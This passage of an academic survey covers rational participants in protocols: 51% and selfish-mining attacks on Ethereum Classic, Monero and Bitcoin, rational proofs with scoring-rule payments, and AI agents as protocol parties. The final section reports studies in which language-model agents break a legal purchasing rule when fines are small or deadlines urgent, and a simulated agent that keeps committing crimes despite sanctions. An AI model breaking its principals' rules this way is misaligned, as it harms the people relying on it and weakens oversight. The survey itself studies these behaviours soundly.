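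The rent came to about \$192,000, and the coins were worth \$5.6 million. The attacker also collected about 13,000 ETC in block rewards, worth roughly \$90,000, which covered almost half the rent.

The Block's *Ethereum Classic experiences 3,693 block-long reorg* (2020) quotes an early, innocent explanation from the head of ETC Labs, who said that a miner had lost internet access while mining. The secret blocks contained only 11 transactions, which would fit that explanation, but the miner also sent the same coins to an exchange on the public chain, which a disconnected miner would not have done.

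Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* reports that the same attacker replaced another 4,236 blocks on 5 and 6 August and spent about 238,000 ETC (\$1.68 million) twice. The coins were left over from the first attack. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) reports a third attack on 29 August, which replaced more than 7,000 blocks, or about two days of mining.

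These attacks are evidence against the idea that theft ruins the thief by destroying the coin's value. After the second attack, CoinDesk's *Ethereum Classic Suffers Second 51% Attack in a Week* gave the price as \$7.03, down less than 1% in 24 hours. Bitquery's figures for the first attack imply a price of about \$6.94.

Other currencies besides Ethereum Classic have been attacked. The Defiant's *What Is a 51% Attack in Crypto?* cites an MIT count of more than 40 reorganizations of six or more blocks in 2019 and 2020, mostly on small currencies. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) puts the losses from attacks on Bitcoin Gold in May 2018 at over \$17 million. It also reports that some of the reorganizations on Bitcoin Gold in early 2020 appeared to be retaliation, in which a victim mines on the original branch until it is the longest again. Models with passive users leave this out, but an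 attacker who expects retaliation has to include the possible fight in the cost of the attack.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025, Qubic, another blockchain project, announced that it had taken over 51% of the mining on Monero, a currency designed for privacy. Monero's blocks do not show who mined them, so Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks by combining records from Monero nodes, Qubic's instructions to its miners, data collected by Monero users and keys that Qubic later disclosed.

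They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, an average share of 23.38%. The share approached or passed 50% in a few individual hours but never over a whole day. The pool's best-known success, an 18-block reorganization on 14 September, did not require a majority. Qubic found 20 blocks in about 66 minutes. A pool with 40% of the mining power has about a 5% chance of doing this in any given 66 minutes, and Qubic had been trying for weeks.

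Lee and Kim then examined ten periods in which Qubic seemed to be withholding blocks. Its average share of the power in these periods was 28.33%. When a Qubic block tied with someone else's, other miners almost never built on Qubic's, because it usually reached them later. Selfish mining then pays only for pools with more than a third of the power, so Qubic should have lost by it, and it did:

| | Qubic's share of accepted blocks in the ten periods |
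|---|---|
| Honest mining | 28.33% |
| Eyal and Sirer's strategy, by their formula | 24.56% |
| What Qubic obtained | 25.75% |

Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so Qubic recovered some of the loss when the puzzle became easier. Over the ten periods and the intervals that followed them, it still earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

The theory was therefore right about the strategy's returns, but a miner who cared only about block rewards would not have chosen it. Poor execution may be part of the explanation. At eleven points in the chain, Qubic mined two blocks on the same parent, so at least one was certain to be wasted. Most of these cases date from 14 to 17 August, and Lee and Kim suspect that the pool failed to coordinate its miners.

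Monero users also interfered by reconstructing secret blocks from Qubic's network traffic and trying to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by leaving transactions out of the block templates it shared. It may also have timed some of its block releases in response to this monitoring.

Qubic also had reasons to mine other than earning Monero's rewards. It used the proceeds to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to its miners, and the campaign brought it publicity. At Monero's reward of 0.6 coins per block and the prices of that period, the shortfall of 460 blocks was worth between \$65,000 and \$95,000, which is cheap for advertising. If Qubic aimed to raise its token's price, there is little sign that it succeeded, since the token fell 43.2% between 1 August and 17 October while Monero fell 1.0%. An analyst can still call the campaign rational by assuming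 that the publicity was worth more than the lost blocks. But unless someone measures the value of that publicity independently, the same assumption could explain any loss.

### Searching for selfish mining on Bitcoin

Foundry, the largest Bitcoin pool, has had about 30% of the network's computing power in recent years. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, a pool of this size gains from selfish mining if more than a quarter of the other miners' power would build on its block when it ties with a rival block. No study has shown that Foundry or any other large Bitcoin pool regularly mines selfishly.

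Selfish mining should be noticeable because it makes many blocks stale, meaning that competing blocks displace them from the chain. In one example in *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics* (2015), a selfish pool raises the number of stale blocks from 0.5 a day to about 10.8. Bitcoin developers now cite a stale rate of roughly one in a thousand blocks, or one a week. Monitors miss some stale blocks, but successful selfish mining displaces blocks that have already spread through the network, so it would be hard to hide on this scale.

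Li, Campajola and Tessone (2022), in *Twisted by the Pools*, tested individual miners statistically by counting how often each found two blocks in a row on five currencies, using data up to the end of 2020. A selfish miner produces more such pairs than an honest one because it publishes several blocks together. An honest miner with 30% of the power should find about 450 pairs in 5,000 blocks, and more than 491 would be suspicious.

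Researchers found few signs of selfish mining on Bitcoin, apart from two pairs of miners who might have been sharing new blocks with each other early. But on Monacoin, a small Japanese currency, over 46% of miners looked abnormal in every period in which they were active. Monacoin had reported a selfish-mining attack in May 2018 that caused about \$90,000 in damage.

It is unlikely that nearly half of Monacoin's miners were selfish, since small miners usually lose by mining selfishly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that slow communication can also produce pairs of consecutive blocks from the same miner, because a miner learns of its own block first. Their test also assumes that a miner's share of the mining power stays constant within each period. Suppose an honest miner has 10% of the power for half of a 5,000-block period and 50% for the other half. It averages 30% but should find about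 650 pairs, far above the threshold of 491.

The same problem affected a later analysis of Foundry. *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts* (sorukumar, 2026) found that the pool had mined at least seven blocks in a row 33 times since 2021, about three times as often as expected for a pool with 24% of the mining power. A commenter pointed out that Foundry had been much larger when the streaks occurred. A pool with 30% of the power is almost five times as likely to mine seven blocks in a row as one with 24%. After correcting for this, sorukumar found only 1.19 times the expected number of streaks, which could easily be chance.

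A more careful attacker might escape these tests. Li and colleagues' method requires knowing which addresses belong to the same miner, but a selfish miner can use new addresses. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) cites a proof that a miner with 38.2% of the mining power has a profitable selfish strategy that is statistically undetectable. Foundry usually has less than that.

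A few other blockchains accept Bitcoin miners' work, so their records can preserve stale blocks, which are Bitcoin blocks left out of the main chain. *Introducing the Merge Mining Monitor* (2026) reports that these records show a very high number of stale blocks from the mining pool Foundry on 11 and 12 September 2025, which nobody had yet investigated in detail. A network fault could explain them as well as selfish mining could.

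### A suspicious race in March 2026

On 23 March 2026, the mining pool Foundry won a race that made two of its rivals' blocks stale, one from AntPool and one from ViaBTC. Two-block reorganizations happen on Bitcoin only about once every three years. People who monitor the network compared their logs in *Two block reorg at height 941880*, a discussion started by b10c (2026).

AntPool's block appeared at 15:49:53 UTC and ViaBTC's at 15:51:47. Most of b10c's monitors first detected Foundry's branch when its third block arrived at 15:55:00. One participant concluded that Foundry had withheld its blocks, probably on purpose.

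But another monitor, connected to thousands of computers, had received an announcement of Foundry's first block only three seconds after AntPool's. Just 36 computers announced it, compared with more than 9,900 for AntPool's. That difference is normal, because Bitcoin's standard software does not pass on a block that only ties with one it already has. b10c reproduced the pattern in a small test network. Foundry had also briefly told its miners to build on each of the rival blocks before switching to its own, which a selfish miner would have no reason to do. The logs are less conclusive about Foundry's second block, which first appears at about the same time as the third.

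The mining pool Foundry departed from the usual rule of building on whichever block arrives first. When a pool's block ties with another, the pool should build on its own, because its chance of finding the next block is the same either way but success then earns it two rewards instead of one. *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks* found that AntPool did not switch to its own blocks, even though it has mined about a tenth of all Bitcoin blocks, and could not explain why.

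The gain is small. If one block in a thousand ends in a tie, a pool with 10% of the mining power has the later block in about five ties a year, and would save one of these blocks about every two years. AntPool may not have considered the change worth the trouble. The usual rule is close to an approximate equilibrium for such a pool, but habit would lead to the same behaviour.

### Why large pools hold back

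Selfish mining could be worth much more than this, so indifference to small sums cannot alone explain its absence. One reason may be that a selfish miner loses money until Bitcoin's difficulty adjusts. Lee and Kim point out that Monero's faster adjustment makes it easier to alternate between selfish and honest mining.

Another possible reason that nobody has attacked Bitcoin with a majority, proposed by Budish, is that miners have invested in specialized chips that would become worthless along with the coin. The attacks on other currencies fit this explanation, because the attackers' equipment would have kept some value even if the coin had collapsed. Machines that mined Ethereum Classic in 2020 could go back to mining Ethereum, and Monero runs on ordinary processors. But these currencies also had far less computing power to overcome, so the comparison cannot show whether specialized chips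 or the amount of computing power has protected Bitcoin.

Pools also depend on miners who can leave. According to Finance Magnates' *What is a 51% Attack?*, the pool GHash.io briefly passed 50% of Bitcoin's computing power in mid-2014, then promised to stay below 40%. It could have attacked but gave up some of its size instead, as a pool should if it expects to lose more from mistrust than it could steal, although its operators may never have considered stealing. Fear of detection does not deter a pool like Qubic, which advertised its attack.

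### Building on unchecked blocks

In most models of mining, a miner chooses which branch to extend and when to publish. Real miners also choose whether to check the previous block before building on it. Blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, so a miner who waits six seconds to check each one loses 1% of its mining time. As long as nearly all blocks are valid, a miner earns more by starting to build on each new block before checking it.

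On 4 July 2015, a stricter rule for signatures took effect on Bitcoin, and a miner with outdated software produced a block that broke it. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were building on new blocks without fully checking them. The invalid branch grew to six blocks before the valid one overtook it. Another invalid branch reached three blocks the next day. At 25 bitcoins per block, the miners lost more than \$50,000 in rewards.

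Starting on the next block before checking the last one was a reasonable gamble, but a miner can run the check while mining and switch if it fails. Miners who did this would have abandoned the invalid branch within seconds. The branch's length therefore suggests that miners were careless more than calculating, or that nobody had designed their software for such a case.

Some pools may still start mining on top of a block before they have finished checking it. A miner who has received only the block's header does not know which transactions it contains, and may mine an empty block to avoid repeating any of them. sorukumar found that 1.74% of SpiderPool's blocks were empty, while none of Foundry's 67,531 were. sorukumar also found hundreds of cases in which a pool mined two blocks within 30 seconds, but this is weaker evidence because about 5% of all blocks should follow the previous one that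 quickly by chance.

### Profits from ordering and delay

Early models of mining also assumed a fixed reward for each block. In August 2024, demand for a new service raised the fees in a Bitcoin block from 0.14 to 9.52 bitcoins within two blocks. The higher figure was about three times the fixed reward of 3.125 bitcoins. Badertscher and colleagues' warning about uneven fees applies to such blocks.

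On Ethereum, much of the extra income comes from the order of transactions. In *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, Qin, Zhou and Gervais measured about \$540 million in such profits over the 32 months ending in August 2021. The largest opportunity was worth \$4.1 million, more than 600 times the block reward. But Avarikioti and colleagues found in historical data that the overwhelming majority of opportunities were worth about as much as ordinary transaction fees.

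Traders with automated programs took much of this income and competed by paying for favourable positions in a block. Users lost money, but the protocol allows this because it lets block producers choose the order of transactions. Rewriting the chain to capture someone else's profit would deviate from the protocol, and the largest opportunities, though not the typical ones, were big enough to make that tempting.

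Validators can also earn more by publishing their blocks late. Ethereum assigns each block a slot of twelve seconds, and the other validators are supposed to vote four seconds into it. A proposer who waits can include more profitable trades but risks missing the votes. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues found in *Time Is Money* (2023) that waiting was profitable but that validators were not yet exploiting it. Some staking companies later began delaying their blocks deliberately, so the validators' earlier punctuality was not a stable equilibrium.

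### Who loses a deposit

If slashing deters rational validators, the protocol should rarely have to use it, and the few cases should be mistakes. This is roughly what has happened on Ethereum. By the end of February 2023, when more than 500,000 validators were active, the protocol had slashed 226. A single accident at the company Staked accounted for 75 of them in February 2021. In September 2025, the protocol slashed 39 more in one incident after operators made errors during maintenance. Slashing usually happens because an operator runs the same validator on two machines, which then sign conflicting messages.

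A low number of deliberate offences is weak evidence of deterrence, though, because a single validator normally has nothing to gain by signing two blocks. In April 2023, one validator exploited a flaw in the system that delivers blocks to validators, signed a conflicting block, and took coins worth more than \$20 million from trading programs. The protocol slashed it, but its entire deposit of 32 ETH was worth less than \$60,000. The deposit was large enough to deter cheating for ordinary rewards, but not for this much.

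### Which assumptions have faced a test

The Ethereum Classic attacks showed that somebody will break the rules when doing so is profitable, anonymous and open to anyone who can afford to rent mining power. One attacker is enough to show this, but the theory of rational protocols usually makes the stronger assumption that every participant takes every profitable deviation. AntPool's handling of ties and the validators who published on time are evidence against that assumption, at least when the gains are small or the opportunity is new.

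A protocol designer can more easily tolerate participants who overlook a profit than participants who accept a loss. A protocol that relies on penalties fails against a miner like Qubic if the miner's outside benefits exceed the penalty, and it fails against a careless operator however large the penalty. Both cases support models that mix rational and Byzantine participants.

No attack has yet tested the largest deterrents. Validators with a third of Ethereum's stake have never deliberately finalized two conflicting histories, and nobody has used a majority of Bitcoin's mining power to steal. None of the attackers discussed in this section has been shown to have financed an attack by betting against the currency, as Ford and Böhme expect attackers to do. Deterrence would explain this, but so would the difficulty of finding accomplices, and the record is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

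The blockchain evidence also has little bearing on rational secret sharing. Miners want payment rather than exclusive knowledge, and a miner who withholds a block can keep mining under another name the next day.

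## From selfish parties to a paid prover

Rational parties also appear in the theory of proofs, where one person needs an answer that another can compute. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover before accepting or rejecting its claim. Under the usual standard, as given in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* (2018), the verifier should accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover strategy should get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. The prover may lie in any way and for any reason, like a malicious party in ordinary cryptography.

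Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, assume instead that the prover wants money. In their telling, the wizard Merlin has grown tired of proving theorems to King Arthur for free. Arthur therefore offers a payment $R$ that depends on Merlin's answer and some coin tosses. If Arthur wants the value of a function $f$ at $x$, he designs the payment so that

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,f(x))]>\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{for every wrong answer } y.$$

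Arthur must be able to calculate the payment quickly, and it can be neither negative nor larger than a fixed budget.

Azar and Micali say that replacing a potentially malicious agent with a rational one "is not new" and is central to rational multiparty computation. They cite Shoham and Tennenholtz, Halpern and Teague, and Katz's survey, and list rational cryptography among their keywords. Micali had worked in both fields, having co-invented interactive proofs and co-written the protocols with envelopes and a ballot box.

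Rational proofs borrow from rational cryptography the assumption that parties follow their own interests, but not its protocols or equilibrium concepts. Their payments come from scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting honest probabilities. Azar (2014) explains in *Super-efficient rational proofs* that computer scientists usually rely on a proof to guarantee an expert's answer, while economists usually rely on incentives.

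### Paying for an answer that nobody checks

Suppose Arthur has a formula with 100 yes-or-no variables and wants to know what fraction of the $2^{100}$ possible assignments satisfy it. He cannot test them all, but Merlin can work out the answer. Merlin reports a fraction $q$. Arthur then picks one assignment at random, tests it, and pays

$$\begin{cases}1+2q-q^2-(1-q)^2 & \text{if it satisfies the formula},\\ 1+2(1-q)-q^2-(1-q)^2 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

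This is Brier's rule, a quadratic scoring rule published in a weather journal in 1950, with a constant added so that Merlin never owes Arthur money. If the true fraction is 0.3, Merlin can expect the following:

| Merlin's report | Payment if the assignment satisfies the formula | Payment if it does not | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.82 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
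| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |

The average for an honest report is $0.3\times1.02+0.7\times1.82=1.58$. Reporting 0.5 instead costs Merlin 0.08. In general, if the true fraction is $p$, his expected payment is

$$1+p^2+(1-p)^2-2(p-q)^2.$$

Merlin's report affects only the last term, which is zero if he tells the truth and negative otherwise. Telling the truth therefore pays him the most, whatever the true fraction is.

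A simpler payment would not make the truth Merlin's best report. If Arthur paid $q$ when the assignment satisfied the formula and $1-q$ when it did not, Merlin would average 0.58 by truthfully reporting 0.3 and 0.70 by reporting 0. The factors of 2 are also necessary, because without them Merlin's best report would be 0.4. Azar and Micali leave them out of one version of their payment rule, apparently by mistake.

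Arthur never checks Merlin's answer. A single assignment that satisfies the formula is consistent with any fraction above zero, so the test cannot expose a lie. Arthur trusts the answer because he believes that Merlin can find the correct one and wants the highest payment.

Rational proofs with a constant number of rounds can decide exactly the yes-or-no problems in the counting hierarchy. Researchers believe this class is far larger than what ordinary interactive proofs can decide in a constant number of rounds. With polynomially many rounds, rational proofs and ordinary interactive proofs are equally powerful.

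### Setting the utilities

In secret sharing, the designer can shape only the messages and usually has to estimate the players' utilities. Arthur avoids this problem because he sets the reward himself.

Arthur still has to assume that Merlin cares about average payments. If Merlin dislikes risk and values each payment by its square root, he does better by reporting 0.35 than by honestly reporting 0.3, because the payments for 0.35 are closer together. Arthur can fix this by paying in lottery tickets. Instead of paying 1.02 out of a possible 2, he gives Merlin a 51% chance of winning a fixed prize. Merlin's chance of winning is then 79% if he reports 0.3 and 75% if he reports 0.5, so he should be honest whatever his attitude to risk. Lottery tickets do not help if someone else pays Merlin to lie, because the bribe only has to exceed what he loses by lying.

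Arthur also has no equilibrium to worry about, because Merlin faces a known payment rule and picks the best answer. In secret sharing, whether Alice should broadcast her share depends on what Bob will do, and the designer has to consider dominated strategies, small mistakes and empty threats. Azar and Micali point out that the prover need not be a person who wants money, since their results hold for any process that outputs whatever maximizes the payment function.

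Merlin does have to think ahead if Arthur asks several questions, because a false first answer may change the next question and make it more profitable. Azar and Micali prevent this by making each payment much smaller than the one before. Suppose a payment is at most 1 and any lie costs Merlin at least 0.04. If Arthur multiplies each successive payment by $0.04/1.04$, or about 0.038, all the later payments together come to less than 0.04, which is too little to make up for a lie now.

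In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh let Arthur pay several provers. Under standard assumptions, he can then solve problems he could not solve with one.

### The reward gap

A weakness of both rational secret sharing and rational proofs is that a party may not bother to follow the protocol for a tiny gain. In the formula example, being wrong by a single assignment costs Merlin $2/4^{100}$, or about $10^{-60}$. Nobody would do a long calculation to avoid such a loss. If Arthur asks several questions of this kind, the later payments also become extremely small.

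Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald introduced the reward gap to measure this problem. It is the smallest amount a prover can expect to lose by always giving a wrong answer. A prover who is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ expects to lose at least $\varepsilon$ times the gap.

Suppose Merlin must count the ones in a list of 1,000 bits. Arthur can use the same rule, looking at one random bit instead of testing an assignment. The smallest possible error now costs Merlin $2/1000^2$, or two millionths. If payments are in dollars and counting costs Merlin one cent, Arthur must multiply the payments by 5,000 to make the smallest error cost as much as the work. He might then pay almost \$10,000 for work that costs Merlin one cent.

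This calculation allows for the worst case, in which Merlin skips the work and his guess is off by only one. If Merlin thinks each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing 500 costs him 0.0005 on average, and multiplying the payments by 20 is enough. But Arthur can rely on this only if he knows what Merlin believes about the list, which brings back some of the guesswork that setting the reward was supposed to remove.

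Later definitions require the gap to be at least one over a polynomial in the input length, so that a polynomial budget can cover the cost of the work. The bit-counting task meets this requirement, but the formula does not. In Azar's super-efficient proofs, Arthur needs only logarithmic time and a polynomial budget, and Merlin still loses a lot by lying. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* deals with provers who respond only to losses above a certain size.

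Guo and colleagues also limited the prover's computing power, which allows the protocol to use cryptography. The result is called a rational argument. According to Campanelli and Datta's *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Guo and colleagues built such arguments for circuits of logarithmic depth, with a verifier who reads only a small part of the input. A later paper extended the method to all polynomial-time computations.

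### Many cheap answers

A payment that covers the cost of one honest answer may not keep Merlin honest if he can choose how many questions to answer. *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) considers volunteer computing projects, where people earn rewards for solving as many tasks as they can with limited computing power.

Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 pays 1.50 whatever the truth is, while an honest report earns at most 2 on average. If Merlin can send two blind answers in the time it takes to work out one, he earns 3 by not working. Raising all the payments by the same factor doesn't help, because it raises the income from blind answers too.

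Arthur could subtract 1.50 from every payment, so that blind reports of 0.5 would earn nothing. But an honest Merlin who reported 0.3 would then owe 0.48 whenever the assignment satisfied the formula. Arthur would need a deposit or some other way to collect the money, which rational proofs are meant to avoid.

Campanelli and Gennaro trace the problem to how slowly the payment falls as a report moves away from the truth. They prefer to pay all or nothing. To count the ones in 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, Merlin announces the total and the totals for the two halves. Arthur checks that the halves add up, picks one half at random and asks Merlin for the totals of its two halves. They repeat this until a single pair of bits is left, which Arthur reads himself. He pays only if all the sums add up and the pair matches its announced total.

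The true total is 4. If Merlin claims 5, he might say that the halves contain 3 and 2 ones, although the right half contains only one. Arthur picks the right half with probability 1/2. Merlin must then lie about at least one of its two pairs, and Arthur picks a false pair with probability at least 1/2, so he catches the lie with probability at least 1/4. For a list of $n$ bits, where $n$ is a power of two, this probability is at least $2/n$, twice the figure that Campanelli and Gennaro give.

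One check is not enough to discourage blind answers. Merlin could claim that every pair contains exactly one 1, which is true of about half the pairs in a long random list. Arthur can repeat the check ten times and pay only if Merlin passes every time. A blind answer then earns the payment about once in a thousand attempts, and Arthur still reads at most twenty bits.

Campanelli and Gennaro extend the method to any computation that needs little memory. Merlin states the computer's final state, including the contents of its memory, and then its state halfway through. Arthur picks one half of the computation at random, asks for the state at its midpoint, and repeats this until he has a single step to check. For a computation of 1,024 steps, this takes ten rounds of halving. If the final state is false, at least one half contains an error at each stage, so Arthur finds an error with probability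 at least 1/1,024.

An ordinary interactive proof would need many repetitions to make up for such a low chance of detection, but here that chance may be enough if the payment is large. Suppose the whole computation costs Merlin \$1. He could make up the final state and compute the true midpoints only when Arthur asks for them. On average, he would run about 683 of the 1,024 steps and save 33 cents, while Arthur would catch him only once in 1,024 times. The payment must be more than about \$341 to deter this.

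Campanelli and Gennaro's guarantee for repeated use therefore needs further assumptions. In earlier work, they ruled out computing on demand by having the verifier refuse late answers. They also assumed that a prover who does only part of the work has a correspondingly low chance of finding the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for some tasks, but not if Merlin can look up an old result or reuse work from a similar question.

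### Making sure Arthur pays

Arthur may also be tempted to cheat by refusing to pay or by picking a test that reduces the payment instead of a random one. Azar and Micali assume that he does neither. Campanelli and Datta know of only one study in which the verifier is selfish too, and it covers only certain circuits.

One proposal is to have a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, hold the money and pay Merlin automatically. But exchanging messages with the contract is slow, because each one has to go through the blockchain. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, also try to bring these methods closer to real applications.

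Cryptographers often shorten such conversations with the Fiat–Shamir transform. Merlin calculates Arthur's random choices himself by applying a public hash function, whose outputs look random, to the conversation so far. He can then send the whole proof in a single message. Campanelli and Datta found that two representative rational proofs stop being secure under this transform.

One attack exploits Arthur's reading only part of the input. Suppose Merlin has an honest proof that a list contains an even number of ones. The proof determines which bits Arthur will read, so Merlin can reuse it for another list that differs in a single unread bit. He can then collect the full payment even though the new list contains an odd number of ones.

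Campanelli and Datta tried to block this attack by adding a short digest of the whole list to the hash, so that changing any bit would change Arthur's choices, but other attacks still worked. The formula example suggests why such attacks are hard to prevent. If a hash of Merlin's report determines which assignment Arthur tests, Merlin can try slightly different reports close to 1 until the hash selects an assignment that satisfies the formula. When the true fraction is 0.3, this takes about three attempts, and he earns almost 2 instead of 1.58. The scoring rule rewards honesty only if Merlin must report before he can learn what Arthur will test.

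## AI agents as rational protocol participants

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions on someone's behalf. People already use agents to write code, set prices and make bookings, and these agents increasingly deal with other people's agents. A designer who applies rational cryptography to them has to assume that each one has a utility function, chooses the best response to the others, deviates only alone or in a small group, and cannot break the cryptography. Researchers have tested parts of each assumption, though mostly outside cryptographic protocols.

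### Measuring what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form such a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as a player who maximizes expected utility should.

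Choosing between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. More capable models were again more coherent. Nearly all of them preferred questions resembling what they write about when left to themselves, and avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. Developers had no obvious reason to train some of these preferences into the models, so a protocol designer could not have predicted them from the developers' aims.

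Later studies found less consistent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) rewrote 100 of the outcomes in seven versions each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it, so the study compared all seven versions with the same alternative and checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of these tests when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% and 74.3%. One small dip in a series counts as a failure, so these figures probably overstate how erratic the models are. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also found inconsistencies, in every model it tested, that a single ranking with random errors could not explain.

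A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same across tasks, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

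Unstable preferences matter because a protocol designer often needs to know how much more a player wants one outcome than another. In Gordon and Katz's secret-sharing protocol, suppose a player assigns a utility of 5 to learning the secret alone, 3 to learning it along with everyone else, and 0 to not learning it. The player follows the protocol if fewer than 60% of the iterations are real. If a change of context raised the first utility by a factor of 2.5, to 12.5, the limit would drop to 24%. A protocol with 50% real iterations would then fail, while one with 20% would still work but take five iterations on average instead of two. The designer can therefore tolerate unstable preferences by using a slower protocol, as long as they know how much the preferences can vary. The factor of 2.5 is only an illustration, since the models in these experiments were comparing things like lives saved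 in different countries.

### Whose utility counts

An agent's own tastes may matter little if it acts for a user. When Alice sends an agent to reconstruct a secret, the agent should act on her payoffs, so it first has to learn them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items and to exchange one item for another. The price of an exchange should equal the difference between the two items' values, but no single utility function fitted the models' answers. In an experiment with lotteries, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an agent better through their past choices than through written instructions, largely because they had trouble putting their preferences into words.

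The developer also has influence, since training may make an agent refuse a deviation that its user would welcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, compared this influence with that of a model's own preferences. They first ranked outcomes for seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won. Judges who did not know what the sponsor had promised compared the results:

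| What Zhou and Ackerman changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They did work harder when told to, and did worse work for causes that developers had probably trained them to avoid. Azar and Micali's wizard Merlin tells the truth because he wants the payment. These results give a designer little reason to expect that a model would tell the truth to get its favourite outcome as a reward.

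The experiment measured effort, though, and an agent choosing between sending a share and withholding it might still follow its preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences estimated from models' decisions under uncertainty described their actions much better than their stated preferences did. A designer should therefore observe how an agent behaves in similar protocols instead of relying on the preferences it states.

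### Fines for an agent that owns nothing

In many rational protocols, a party that deviates loses a deposit. An AI agent with no money of its own can only lose its user's money, so the penalty deters the agent only if it tries to protect that money.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier cost \$2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier cost \$5,200. When the instructions stated that the law required a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was \$2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. When the audit was likely and the fine was \$7,200, it always obeyed again.

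Breaking the rule saves \$2,400, so a company that cares only about money should risk the small fine. A purely economic theory has trouble explaining why the agent obeyed when there was no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study in which parents collected their children late from daycare more often after the centre introduced a fine for lateness. The fine had made lateness something parents could pay for, rather than a broken rule. A protocol designer could make the same mistake by setting a deposit too low, and might do better with no deposit.

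Five of the twelve models, by contrast, obeyed every time, with or without the small fine. But when Okamoto and colleagues worded the rule less strictly, kept the small fine and had the user mention an urgent deadline, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time. News of enforcement increased compliance. Grok 4.1 Fast went from obeying 8% of the time to 92% after being told that another company had paid a fine.

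Punishment by other participants has worked poorly on AI agents so far. In a game where players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other, people contributed about twelve tokens more in the final round when punishment was possible. Language models in the same game contributed slightly less, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). In a simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. The agent may have been perfectly rational, but whoever designed the sanctions assumed a different utility function.

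*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests three ways to pay for the harm an agent does: its human sponsor can be liable, it can carry insurance, or it can post a deposit of its own. A larger deposit is not always a better deterrent, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out, because locked money earns nothing. Suppose an agent values next month's income at 99% of this month's and has to keep a \$1,000 deposit locked up for as long as it stays honest. If the money could earn 2% a month elsewhere, honesty costs the agent \$20 every month, which is equivalent to losing \$2,000 today, so it would rather cheat and lose the \$1,000. At 0.5% a month, honesty costs the equivalent of only \$500 today, so the agent would rather stay honest.

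Punishing an agent also requires finding it. Agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so a penalty may fall on a copy that had no part in the offence, or on nobody at all. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. The company would hold the money and computing power the agents need for their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents they trust.

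This argument requires agents that pursue long-term goals and notice when a fine sets them back. Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that current models do so without being instructed to. Arbel and colleagues also expect companies with careless agents to run out of money, leaving those with careful ones. That could work over years, but it does not protect the first people who share a protocol with a careless agent. For agents that are still learning, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a more direct method, subtracting the penalty from the reward that training maximizes.

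### Finding the best response

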